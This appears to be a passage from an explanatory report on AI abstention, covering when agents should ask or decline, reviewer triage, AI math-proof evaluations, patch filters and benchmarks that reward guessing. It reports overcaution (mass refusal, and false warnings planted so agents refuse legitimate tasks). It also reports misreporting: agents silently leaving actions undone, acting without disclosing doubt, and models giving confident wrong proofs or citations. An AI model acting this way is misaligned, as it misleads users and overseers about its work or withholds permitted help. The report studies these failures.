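OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in late 2025, puts more weight on an agreement with the user about which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval. Within those limits, the agent should keep side effects small and make its changes reversible where it can, for instance by backing up a folder before editing it.

The two approaches would often lead to the same action. They differ more when something unexpected happens, because an agreement made in advance may not cover it, while a model's judgement at that moment may be wrong. Neither document requires an action to have a minimum probability of being right. Both mainly shape what the model tends to do, so a team that must be certain a model won't take a particular action, such as deleting a live database, still needs to block it in software.

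### Ways to abstain, and the harm of doing nothing

The best way to abstain depends on what is missing. If the user can supply the missing fact or approval, the agent should ask for it and name the exact action it plans to take. If the request is impossible, for example because its requirements contradict each other, the agent should decline and explain why. If the decision belongs to someone else, or a check keeps failing, it should hand the task over with a record of what it has done and what is still undecided. When waiting is harmful, it can often take a reversible step, such as saving an email as a draft or suspending an account instead of deleting it.

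Stopping without telling the user is a poor way to abstain. Liu and colleagues found that in 18% of the runs where agents should have abstained, the agent left the critical action undone but didn't refuse or ask. This does no immediate damage, but the user may believe the job is finished.

A reversible step is only safe if someone knows about it, because a user who doesn't know about a mistake won't undo it. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a tool for undoing their action. Agents that had previously held back acted more often with the tool, which is reasonable. But of the 12 agents that acted when the search had counted a second record, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those cases.

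Doing nothing is often not neutral, though many safety rules treat it that way. If a website's security certificate expires tonight and the agent declines to renew it, the site goes down. Asking also causes a loss through delay, so the earlier formula for waiting applies to it. If an action has a 2% chance of being wrong and the delay loses 0.3, the agent should go ahead when a mistake loses 9 but ask when it loses 100.

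An agent that stops at every warning also gives attackers a way to disable it. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies attackers who plant a false warning in a document or web page so that an agent refuses a legitimate task. Telling the agent to be more cautious may make this easier. The paper proposes that the agent check the warning against official records or the content itself before it abstains. For the certificate, the agent would look up whether the company has suspended renewals. If the records can't settle the question by tonight and nobody answers, the agent has to compare the harm of a wrong renewal with the harm of the website being down.

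## Sending candidates to human reviewers

An agent can write 200 patches before a programmer has finished reading one, so human review is usually the scarcest check a system has. Sending a candidate to a reviewer is safer than using it unchecked, because the reviewer can reject it. But a system that sends everything leaves its reviewers to find the few good candidates themselves.

### When a candidate is worth reviewing

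Suppose a reviewer can always tell whether a candidate is right, and let *v* be the cost of one review, on the same scale as the benefit *b* and the harm *c*. A right candidate then gets used and a wrong one does no damage, so sending a candidate has an expected value of *pb* − *v*. This is better than discarding it if

*p* > *v* / *b*.

Sending it is also better than using it unchecked if the expected harm from a mistake, (1 − *p*)*c*, is greater than *v*, or equivalently if *p* is below 1 − *v*/*c*. If a review costs 0.1 in the patch example, the system should discard patches that are less than 10% likely to be correct, merge those above 98.9% without review, and send the rest to a reviewer. A patch picked at random from the 200 is 5% likely to be correct, so it isn't worth reviewing. One that has passed the test suite is 49% likely to be correct, which is too low to merge it without review,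 but reviewing it is worth 0.39 on average.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they accept a share *T* of right candidates and a share *F* of wrong ones, *p* has to exceed

(*v* + *Fc*) / (*Tb* + *Fc*).

If a reviewer accepts 95% of correct patches and 5% of wrong ones, a patch should be sent for review only if its chance of being correct is at least 39%, up from 10%. The threshold rises this much because a wrong merge does 90 times as much harm as a review costs.

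Reviewing one patch takes time the reviewer could spend on another. If a team can read 20 patches a week and 30 strong candidates are waiting, reading a patch that is only 20% likely to be correct would mean skipping a better one, even if the reviewer never makes mistakes. When patches take different amounts of time to read, the team should start with those that offer the most expected benefit per hour. If two patches would be equally useful, one that is 30% likely to be correct and takes ten minutes to read should come before one that is 60% likely and takes an hour.

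### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected in a public database. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems still listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and has its own AI verifier. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports what was left after each stage of checking.

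| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Open problems | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Answers that solved the intended problem | 13 |

The other 137 gradable answers were fundamentally wrong. The verifier rejected 488 answers, which the mathematicians then didn't have to read, but nobody knows how many of those were correct. An answer that passed had a 6.5% chance of solving the intended problem, so by the formula above, reading it was worthwhile only if such a solution was worth more than 15 reviews.

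Even that may be too generous, because 8 of the 13 solutions were already in the literature. The team's experts thought that none of the other five would make a research paper by itself. Feng and colleagues also point out that people who claim AI speeds up science usually count the successes but not the time humans spend checking failures.

The team reviewed the answers in two stages. First, mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the problem's field, read the answers quickly and cut the pool to 27, accepting that they would make some mistakes. Specialists then examined the remaining 27. The slowest part was finding out whether a correct proof was new and whether it answered the right question. At one point the team counted nine new solutions, but further literature searches reduced that to five.

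Fifty answers were technically correct but solved problems that Erdős had not meant to ask, many of them trivial. Some problem statements contained copying errors or omissions. More often, a term had several legitimate meanings and Aletheia picked the wrong one, because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. "Convolution", for example, can mean combining two sequences by pairing terms whose positions add up to *n* or terms whose positions multiply to *n*, so a proof about one kind may not answer a question about the other.

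Giving the agent the site's definitions would probably have prevented many of these errors. It would also help if the agent began each answer by stating how it interpreted ambiguous terms, so that a reviewer could reject a wrong interpretation before checking the proof. But this would not have caught the error in problem 75. Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution to the problem as listed. The site had copied the wording accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts then explained that Erdős's wording was flawed.

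### First Proof

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a test of ten problems from their own research whose solutions were unpublished, and gave everyone about a week to try them. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers had already tried public models, which confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two of the proofs were correct.

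Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of Aletheia, with different underlying models, on ten problems. Both versions offered proofs for the same six problems. On the other four, they either reported that they had found no solution or ran out of time. The team had designed Aletheia to filter its own work in this way. Experts have little time to check proofs, and the team suspects that many researchers would accept fewer solutions if they were more reliable.

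| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Wrong | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No answer | No answer |

DeepMind's headline result of six correct answers out of six counts only the better of two answers to each problem, one from version A and one from version B. People chose the better answer, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the choice drew on their own expertise. The headline result therefore leaves out all three errors, two in version A's six answers and one in version B's six. A mathematician with access to both versions would have had to read twelve proofs to find the nine correct ones. Both versions abstained on four problems without human help, so the selection doesn't affect those abstentions.

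Version A's proof for problem 7 shows why this reading takes expertise. It used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a space's shape, without establishing the conditions the rule requires. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) explains that an AI checker has trouble refuting this step because counterexamples are hard to find online and a harmless assumption elsewhere easily distracts the checker. Problem 7 had also needed more exchanges than usual with Aletheia's own verifier. As with resampling, a pass that comes only after many failures may deserve extra suspicion.

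OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems, and its chief scientist first said that six were probably correct. Within a week, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) withdrew the claim for problem 2, leaving five. People had suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked for clearer proofs after expert feedback and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled test. The five included problems 4 and 6, which Aletheia had declined, so one system's abstention does not mean that another system cannot solve the problem.

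Some of the February solutions were almost impossible to vet, according to *First Proofs second batch of math problems test AI* (Harvard Mathematics Department). For the second round, in June, the organisers therefore ran the systems themselves, with new problems and no human help. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30 experts graded 39 anonymous solutions from four systems. Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system. The best single system solved six, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), published in *Nature*. No system chose to withhold an answer, and a technical fault caused the one missing solution.

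The experts met for two days, which comes to about a day and a half of expert time per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the four systems, cost about $12 per problem. The systems' proofs were also hard to read efficiently. Many explained the routine steps in great detail but covered the difficult ones only briefly, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. A reviewer of such a proof should probably check the hardest step and its citations first.

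Abouzaid and colleagues asked referees to class an error as minor, rather than major, if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without another review. The same test would suit patches, because a candidate that needs a second review takes twice as much of the reviewer's time.

The third round, in October, penalised wrong answers. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a missing answer scored 0. If a right proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, the acceptance threshold is 50%. First Proof (2026) reports that a system called ProofCouncil got nine problems right and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven, for a total of $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, made major errors in all ten of its submissions. Reviewing those ten proofs took about 13 days of expert time, if each took the average reviewing time.

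Anthropic's system, Siege, declined five of the ten problems, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that three of Siege's five submissions were right. Astra submitted ten proofs and got 70% of them right, compared with Siege's 60%. Five submissions are too few to say much about Siege's reliability, but they show that a system can abstain often and still be wrong often. Other systems solved every problem that Siege declined.

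### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

When a proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, no referee has to follow the argument, so checking it is no longer the bottleneck. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need almost a year to read a ten-million-line proof, but a computer can check it without taking up any expert's time.

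A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about a set of Lean proofs from OpenAI. For a famous problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, this is a short job, however long the proof is. The hypothesis is that wherever the zeta function equals zero, except at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is 1/2. A reviewer has to check that the formal version defines the function correctly, excludes only those zeros and adds no assumptions.

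With ordinary proofs, 1,000 attempts at one problem could require 1,000 human reviews, but with formal proofs, a person reads the statement once and the computer rejects every attempt that fails to prove it. This makes *v* per candidate tiny, so a system can keep trying even when each attempt has very little chance of success.

The Erdős problems are a harder case because much of the trouble came from how they were stated. A formal proof of the flawed version of problem 75 would pass every check and still not answer the question Erdős meant to ask. Feng and colleagues note that formal proof also can't reveal whether a result is already known. After more than 160 years of discussion, mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but an obscure problem may have been stated in only one published sentence. For such problems, the agent should have an expert approve the formal statement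 before it searches for a proof.

### Declining bugs before trying to fix them

Most software has no formal statement, like one in Lean, that captures everything a programmer wants, so people still have to read patches. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Abstain and Validate*, tested two filters at Google that reduce the number of bad patches people have to read. They had a repair agent try 20 times to fix each of 174 human-reported bugs. Each bug had a hidden test that showed whether a patch worked. A single attempt worked 11% of the time.

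The first filter runs before the agent starts. A small language model reads only the bug report and estimates the agent's chance of success, following guidelines such as checking whether the report describes a clear problem and points to a precise place in the code. If the estimate is below 50%, the system declines the bug, which saves computation and reviewers' time.

The second filter judges finished patches. It first removes those that break the build or fail existing tests. A model then reads the bug report and the original code and writes a description of what a correct fix should do. Another call to the model compares the patch with that description and returns a verdict and a confidence score. Without the written description, the filter accepted 64% of bad patches instead of 28%.

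The table shows the results, followed by the total value of reviewing one patch for each remaining bug. The total assumes that a working patch is worth 1, that the patch shown is picked at random from those left, and that the reviewer makes no mistakes.

| Filters | Bugs left | Patches that work | Value if a review costs 0.05 | If it costs 0.1 | If it costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 10.9 | 2.2 | −15.2 |
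| Decline unpromising bugs | 39 | 21% | 6.3 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Also reject patches judged wrong | 33 | 29% | 7.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Also require a high score | 25 | 35% | 7.5 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Also require a very high score | 12 | 53% | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

If reading a patch costs a twentieth of what a fix is worth, the programmers should read one for every bug. If it costs a fifth, they should use the strictest filter, even though it leaves them with patches for only 12 bugs. So a team that doesn't know how long its reviews take can't tell which filter to use.

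The filters also discard good work. The reported rates imply that the agent could fix 47 of the 174 bugs within 20 attempts, and that the first filter kept only about 17 of those. Its predictions were also much too high. It kept bugs with a predicted success rate of at least 50%, but single attempts on them worked only 21% of the time. Cambronero and colleagues only needed the predictions to rank the bugs well, but a team that used them as probabilities in the formula would send too many patches to review.

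Declining bugs at the start improved results even though the second filter also read the bug report. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that a model is more likely to conclude that an attempt succeeded when it sees a finished patch. The models in the study are no longer current, and a stronger repair agent would start from a higher success rate.

### When security reports arrive faster than fixes

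Even correct reports can overwhelm the people who receive them. When an AI system reports a security flaw in a program, the program's maintainer has to reproduce the flaw, write a fix and release it. If reports arrive faster than the maintainer can do this, a backlog builds up.

Better accuracy alone would not clear such a backlog. If a maintainer can handle 10 reports a week and 50 arrive, 40 go unanswered even if all 50 are correct, and a serious flaw may wait behind trivial ones. The sender can help by ranking the reports by how much damage each flaw could do. Attaching a tested fix and a program that triggers the flaw also reduces the time each report takes.

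The sender also has little reason to hold back, because the maintainer does the review. A company that ignores the maintainer's time would set *v* close to zero and report almost anything. It should instead set *v* to the time the maintainer spends on a review, even when the maintainer is a volunteer. The bar for reporting a dangerous flaw would still be low. If preventing an attack is worth 1,000 reviews, a report that is 5% likely to be right is well worth sending. A report of a harmless flaw can wait until the queue is shorter.

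### What an AI answer does to the person reading it

The value of a review depends on whether the reviewer is willing to reject a bad candidate or admit uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this willingness in 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could see an AI model's answers. The researchers had chosen questions that the model nearly always got wrong.

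| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| The same, with prepared AI answers | 44% | 3% |
| Advice on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

(The table leaves out one experiment, in which people also rated their confidence and declined less often in every group.)

When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with AI got 9.2%. The group with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right by themselves. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the experiment that measured it.

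In the version with payments, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining earned nothing, so answering was again worthwhile only above 50% confidence. People who were shown the AI's advice automatically got about 14% of questions right and declined 7%, which works out to a loss of 6.5 cents per question. Those without AI lost less than a cent per question. The payments made people somewhat more careful with the advice, but they still declined far less often than people who never saw it.

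These participants were not expert reviewers, the sums were small, and the advice was almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues do not know whether people stop declining to the same extent when the AI is usually right. Participants also had no built-in way to check an answer about a film, whereas a programmer can run a patch. The results apply most directly to candidates that a reviewer has to judge from memory or general knowledge.

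### Showing one candidate, several or none

Showing a candidate to a reviewer does harm beyond taking up reading time if it makes the reviewer more likely to accept a mistake. In the patch example, a reviewer who accepts 5% of wrong patches should see only patches that are at least 39% likely to be correct. If the patches are so persuasive that the reviewer accepts 30% of wrong ones, that threshold rises to 77%. A patch that has only passed the test suite is 49% likely to be correct, so it is then no longer worth showing.

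When no candidate meets the standard, the system should therefore show the reviewer none of them, not even its best guess as a starting point. It can still pass on the question, the relevant files and a record of which checks failed. The reviewer is then free to answer independently or to conclude that nobody knows yet.

If one candidate meets the threshold, the system can show it along with the evidence for it and the step most likely to be wrong. For questions of judgement, it is probably better for the reviewer to write down an answer, or "I don't know", before seeing the candidate. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test this order, but it would preserve a judgement that the candidate can't influence.

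Seeing several candidates might make a reviewer more cautious, because the candidates can disagree. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that conflicting sources in a web search can make people pause, whereas a language model gives a single decisive answer. None of these studies tested whether a set of AI answers has the same effect. A set could also mislead reviewers into assuming that one of the answers must be right. Reviewers should therefore judge each candidate separately, rather than pick a favourite, and be able to reject them all.

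Showing reviewers several candidates works best when each is quick to check. In another part of the Google study, each bug came with a test that reproduced it. A random patch that passed this test was correct 50% of the time, and a set of four contained at least one correct patch 74% of the time. The three extra patches add 24 percentage points, so reading them is worthwhile if each review costs less than 8% of the value of a fix. If the four patches are near-copies, the reviewer learns little from the last three, so the system should group similar patches and show one from each group.

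## Testing and training a system to abstain

A reviewer sees only the candidates a system passes on, so a team has to test the system on cases with known answers to find out whether it withholds the ones it should. Suppose a system answers ten questions and gives a confidence for each. The table lists the answers from most to least confident, and each row shows the result of giving that answer and all those above it while abstaining on the rest. In the last two columns, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 or 9 points, depending on the column.

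| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Score if an error loses 1 | Score if an error loses 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | right | 10% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | right | 20% | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 91% | wrong | 30% | 33% | 1 | −7 |
| 88% | right | 40% | 25% | 2 | −6 |
| 80% | right | 50% | 20% | 3 | −5 |
| 74% | right | 60% | 17% | 4 | −4 |
| 66% | wrong | 70% | 29% | 3 | −13 |
| 55% | right | 80% | 25% | 4 | −12 |
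| 42% | wrong | 90% | 33% | 3 | −21 |
| 30% | wrong | 100% | 40% | 2 | −30 |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. With thousands of answers, it is usually smooth and rises to the right. Its average height, here 22%, measures how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. Putting all six right answers first would give 11%, and a random order would give 40% on average. The best place to stop depends on the harm from an error. The system should give only two answers if an error loses 9, but six or eight if an error loses 1.

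A single accuracy figure doesn't show how well a model abstains. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%, but the second also gives right answers to 72%, against about 5% for the first. These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also be 99% right on the 5% of questions where it is most confident. A fair comparison measures both models' error rates when they answer the same share of questions.

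A refusal rate is no better by itself. A system that abstained on four of the ten questions at random would have the same refusal rate as one with a 70% cut-off, but its expected error rate would be 40% instead of 17%.

### Measuring both kinds of mistake

With a cut-off of 70%, the system in the table withholds three of its four wrong answers (75%) and gives five of its six right ones (83%). *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores abstention by adding these two percentages and subtracting 100%, which comes to 58% here. Perfect abstention scores 100%, and abstaining at random scores 0% on average.

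Calculating this for a real model requires knowing what it would have answered, so Zong and colleagues ask for a best guess after each abstention and grade the guess. They tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. With no special instructions, 53% of its answers were wrong. With a prompt to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the error rate fell to 22%, but the model answered only 29% of the questions and kept only 47% of its right answers. The same prompt made a small Llama model answer only 0.2% of the questions, which would look like a success if judged only by the number of wrong answers.

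Some questions have no right answer, so any answer to them is a mistake. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, therefore distinguishes five outcomes. On a question the system should answer, it can be right, be wrong or abstain. On a question it should decline, it can only be wrong or abstain. A test with only one kind of question can't detect both too much abstention and too little.

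### Why most tests reward guessing

Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 1% sure of its answer then gains 0.01 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors begin when a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit that it doesn't know, but developers want their models to do well on tests. Of the ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could score that reply below an answer that contained a falsehood.

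Tests affect models most directly when developers also train on them. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that, when used as a training reward, gives nothing to any reply without the matching number. In early experiments, Terven and colleagues trained one version of each of three models with a reward only for right answers, and another version with a penalty for errors as well. On new questions scored with a penalty for errors, the versions trained with a penalty scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question, where a right and a wrong answer are 1 point apart. Some advantage was to be expected, since these versions were trained on the kind of scoring used in the test.

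The repair is to subtract points for errors. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses *x* and an abstention earns 0, the acceptance threshold is *x*/(1 + *x*), so guessing pays only above that level of confidence. Setting the threshold equal to a chosen confidence target *t* and solving for the penalty gives

*x* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% target, which is a slip.)

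Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its target. One model can then be best at every target by adjusting how often it answers. If the target is hidden, a model that abstains often and one that rarely does are each best under some penalty, so their ranking depends on an undisclosed penalty. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls tests that state the target "open-rubric". It recommends making open-rubric versions of existing tests, because separate tests for hallucination rarely reach the leaderboards that developers care about.

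Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" is crude, because it treats a date that is off by a day like a dangerous drug dose and ignores partly hedged answers. The right penalty for a wrong answer also differs between users. Kate Soule, who works on IBM's language models, warned in an IBM Think article that a model that says "I don't know" to everything isn't useful. A formula that only penalized wrong answers would produce such a model, but the one above also rewards right answers.

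A more practical objection is that stating a penalty may not change how models behave, and the evidence below largely supports this. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to control a model through its prompt. It is less of a problem for a test, because a model that doesn't adjust to the penalty still loses points, which gives its developer a reason to fix it.

### What has changed since

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which implies a confidence target of 50%. Scores run from −100 to 100. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test that November, even the best models scored only slightly above 0. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience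 v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 means it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and under 5% wrong. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer and 1 point for each right one, Carbon would score about 17 and Fable about −130. Fable would come out ahead only if the penalty were less than about half a point. Even a test with a penalty therefore can't show which model is better for everyone, but publishing the shares of right and wrong answers lets users apply their own penalty.

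Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Carbon's rate is 11%, while the older Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rate of 88%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The two figures come from different versions of the test, but that difference can't explain such a large gap. A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly everything. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on an earlier leaderboard, at 1%.

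The third round of First Proof, described earlier, also penalised wrong answers.

### Questions with no right answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, for a total of over 35,000 questions. The reasons to abstain include unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, and missing details in the question or its context. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The team made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting the information before the final sentence from ordinary ones.

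They tested 20 models and measured recall, the share of questions needing abstention on which a model did abstain. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was generally high. Recall varied from almost perfect on one dataset to almost zero on another, and larger Llama models did hardly any better than small ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Letting one of them reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution and still not state this in their answers.

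An AI judge decided what counted as abstaining, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. Later results are mixed. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a newer 14-billion-parameter model standard training in mathematics, which raised its average mathematics accuracy from 47% to 67%. On AbstentionBench, its combined score for precision and recall rose from 54 to 61 when the prompt didn't mention abstaining, but fell from 70 to 65 when it did. Adding a stage that taught the model to tell sound reasoning from flawed improved abstention by 5.6 points over the standard training, and mathematics by 2.2.

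Another 2026 test, SOOHAK, includes 99 mathematics problems that contain contradictions or lack necessary assumptions. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reports that no model identified the flaw in even half of them. More computing helped models solve problems but did not help them decline the flawed ones. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro; newer models may do better.

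In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (October 2026), Kim and Jung removed the right option from each of 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. In the prompt, they told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and said that a right choice would score 4 points, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0. The last column covers only the questions that a model had got right every time when the right option was included.

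| Model | Right when the option was listed | Abstained when it was missing | Wrong choices on questions it had always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 88% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96% | 90% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 79% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78% | 48% | 46% |

These models sometimes chose wrong answers to problems they could solve, as Jev did with its arithmetic menus. Gemini 3.0 Flash's figure in the last column rose from 9% to 31% when the prompt gave only the penalty and didn't mention that every option might be invalid.

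The size of the penalty made almost no difference, but this was a weak test. With 4 points for a right choice, penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 make guessing worthwhile above 11%, 20% and 33% confidence, so a model needs little caution even under the largest penalty. The study also doesn't show how often the same instructions would make a model reject a list that contained the right option. The paired tests of agents described earlier measure both unnecessary abstention and failure to abstain.

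### Prompts, rewards and outside rules

Prompting is the easiest way to make a model abstain. The I-CALM prompt contains a request for the model's confidence in its answer, the points for each outcome, and principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the PopQA questions and got 36% of those wrong.

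Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM targets errors 28.7% better, on average over three models, than withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence. Nearly all of that gain comes from one small Llama model, on which I-CALM did 78% better. It did 16% better on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8% worse on GPT-5 mini. So for a stronger model, asking for its confidence in each answer and withholding those below a cut-off may work just as well.

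They also varied the points for GPT-5 mini and left out the list of principles. The fourth column shows the minimum confidence at which the model should answer to maximize its points.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Confidence needed | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 41.8% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | never worth answering | 28.5% |

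The model was clearly not calculating expected points. Penalizing errors a hundred times as heavily had no useful effect. A large reward for abstaining helped somewhat, but a model maximizing expected points would then have abstained on every question. A team can adjust a prompt at any time, but it has to measure what each version does.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes several responses to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One method, TruthRL, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Zhang and colleagues retrained three models with the reward for abstaining set to 0.5, and again with it set to −0.5. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. Similarly, Terven and colleagues found that for a model trained to follow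 a confidence target in its prompt, raising the target from 65% to 85% lowered the share of questions it answered by only 2 percentage points.

One possible reason, they point out, is that when every response in a group is an answer, a higher penalty in their scoring lowers all the scores equally. The comparison between responses stays the same, so the model learns nothing about the penalty. It can learn when to abstain only from groups in which some responses abstain.

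Alternatively, a selector outside the model can estimate the chance that each answer is right, and the system releases only those above a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues asked why TruthRL often beats this approach, and found that TruthRL mostly teaches the model to answer better. Of the answers the trained model withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong before training. When a selector that measured agreement between repeated answers was applied to the untrained model, 84.6% of the answers it withheld were wrong.

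So they trained models only for accuracy and added a selector afterwards. At the same coverage, the best version averaged an error rate 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's and won 17 of 27 comparisons. Most of the advantage came from the one reasoning model, and the methods were about equal on the other two. Training for accuracy sometimes made a model's own confidence less informative, so the selector has to be refitted after each round of training.

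Like any calibrated threshold, an outside selector may fail on new kinds of questions. Terven and colleagues' selector did well on the trivia questions it was built for. On a second set of questions, 43% of the answers it released were wrong, and it scored slightly below a system that always abstains.

The rule can also rely on evidence instead of confidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tests a system that splits scientific claims into conditions, uses a separate model to check each condition against published text, and abstains when the evidence is weak. Abstaining cut errors substantially, while switching to a different language model changed accuracy only modestly.

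| Method | Can a team change the threshold later? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with points or instructions | Yes, but the effect is hard to predict | Can cause mass refusal |
| Training with a reward for abstaining | Barely, even by retraining | Fixes how often the model answers |
| Outside selector | Yes, by changing one number | Needs labelled cases like the real ones |
| Training for accuracy, plus a selector | Yes, by changing one number | Needs a new selector after each training round |

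Adding a selector to a model that already abstains restores only some of the control, because the selector can withhold more answers but can't recover those the model never gave. For a team that can train its model, training for accuracy and adding a separate selector looks like the best default. The evidence comes from models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answering short factual questions, and nobody has shown that the finding holds for large models or for agents.

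### A short audit for a deployed system

An audit has to cover declined cases as well as accepted ones. The one below assumes an acceptance threshold of 90%.

1. **Log every decision.** Record the task, the candidates and their scores, the threshold, the decision and the reason for it. Include the versions of the model, prompt and verifier, and anything learned later, such as a user's correction or a reverted patch.
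2. **Grade 100 random accepted cases.** This is the weekly check for a rising error rate described earlier.
3. **Grade 150 declined cases.** Take 100 from just below the cut-off and 50 at random from the rest. If the system declined before writing an answer, ask it for a best guess. If it declined an action, grade the proposed action without carrying it out.
4. **Add 60 tasks with no good candidate.** If the system declines all 60, the team can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 5% of such tasks. Include some ordinary tasks with known answers, so that a system that declines everything doesn't pass.
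5. **Check the grader.** When Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 automatically graded responses, 40 of those marked wrong were right but worded differently. They had not picked the 150 purely at random, so the usual rate may be lower, but a person should reread a sample of the automatic grades.

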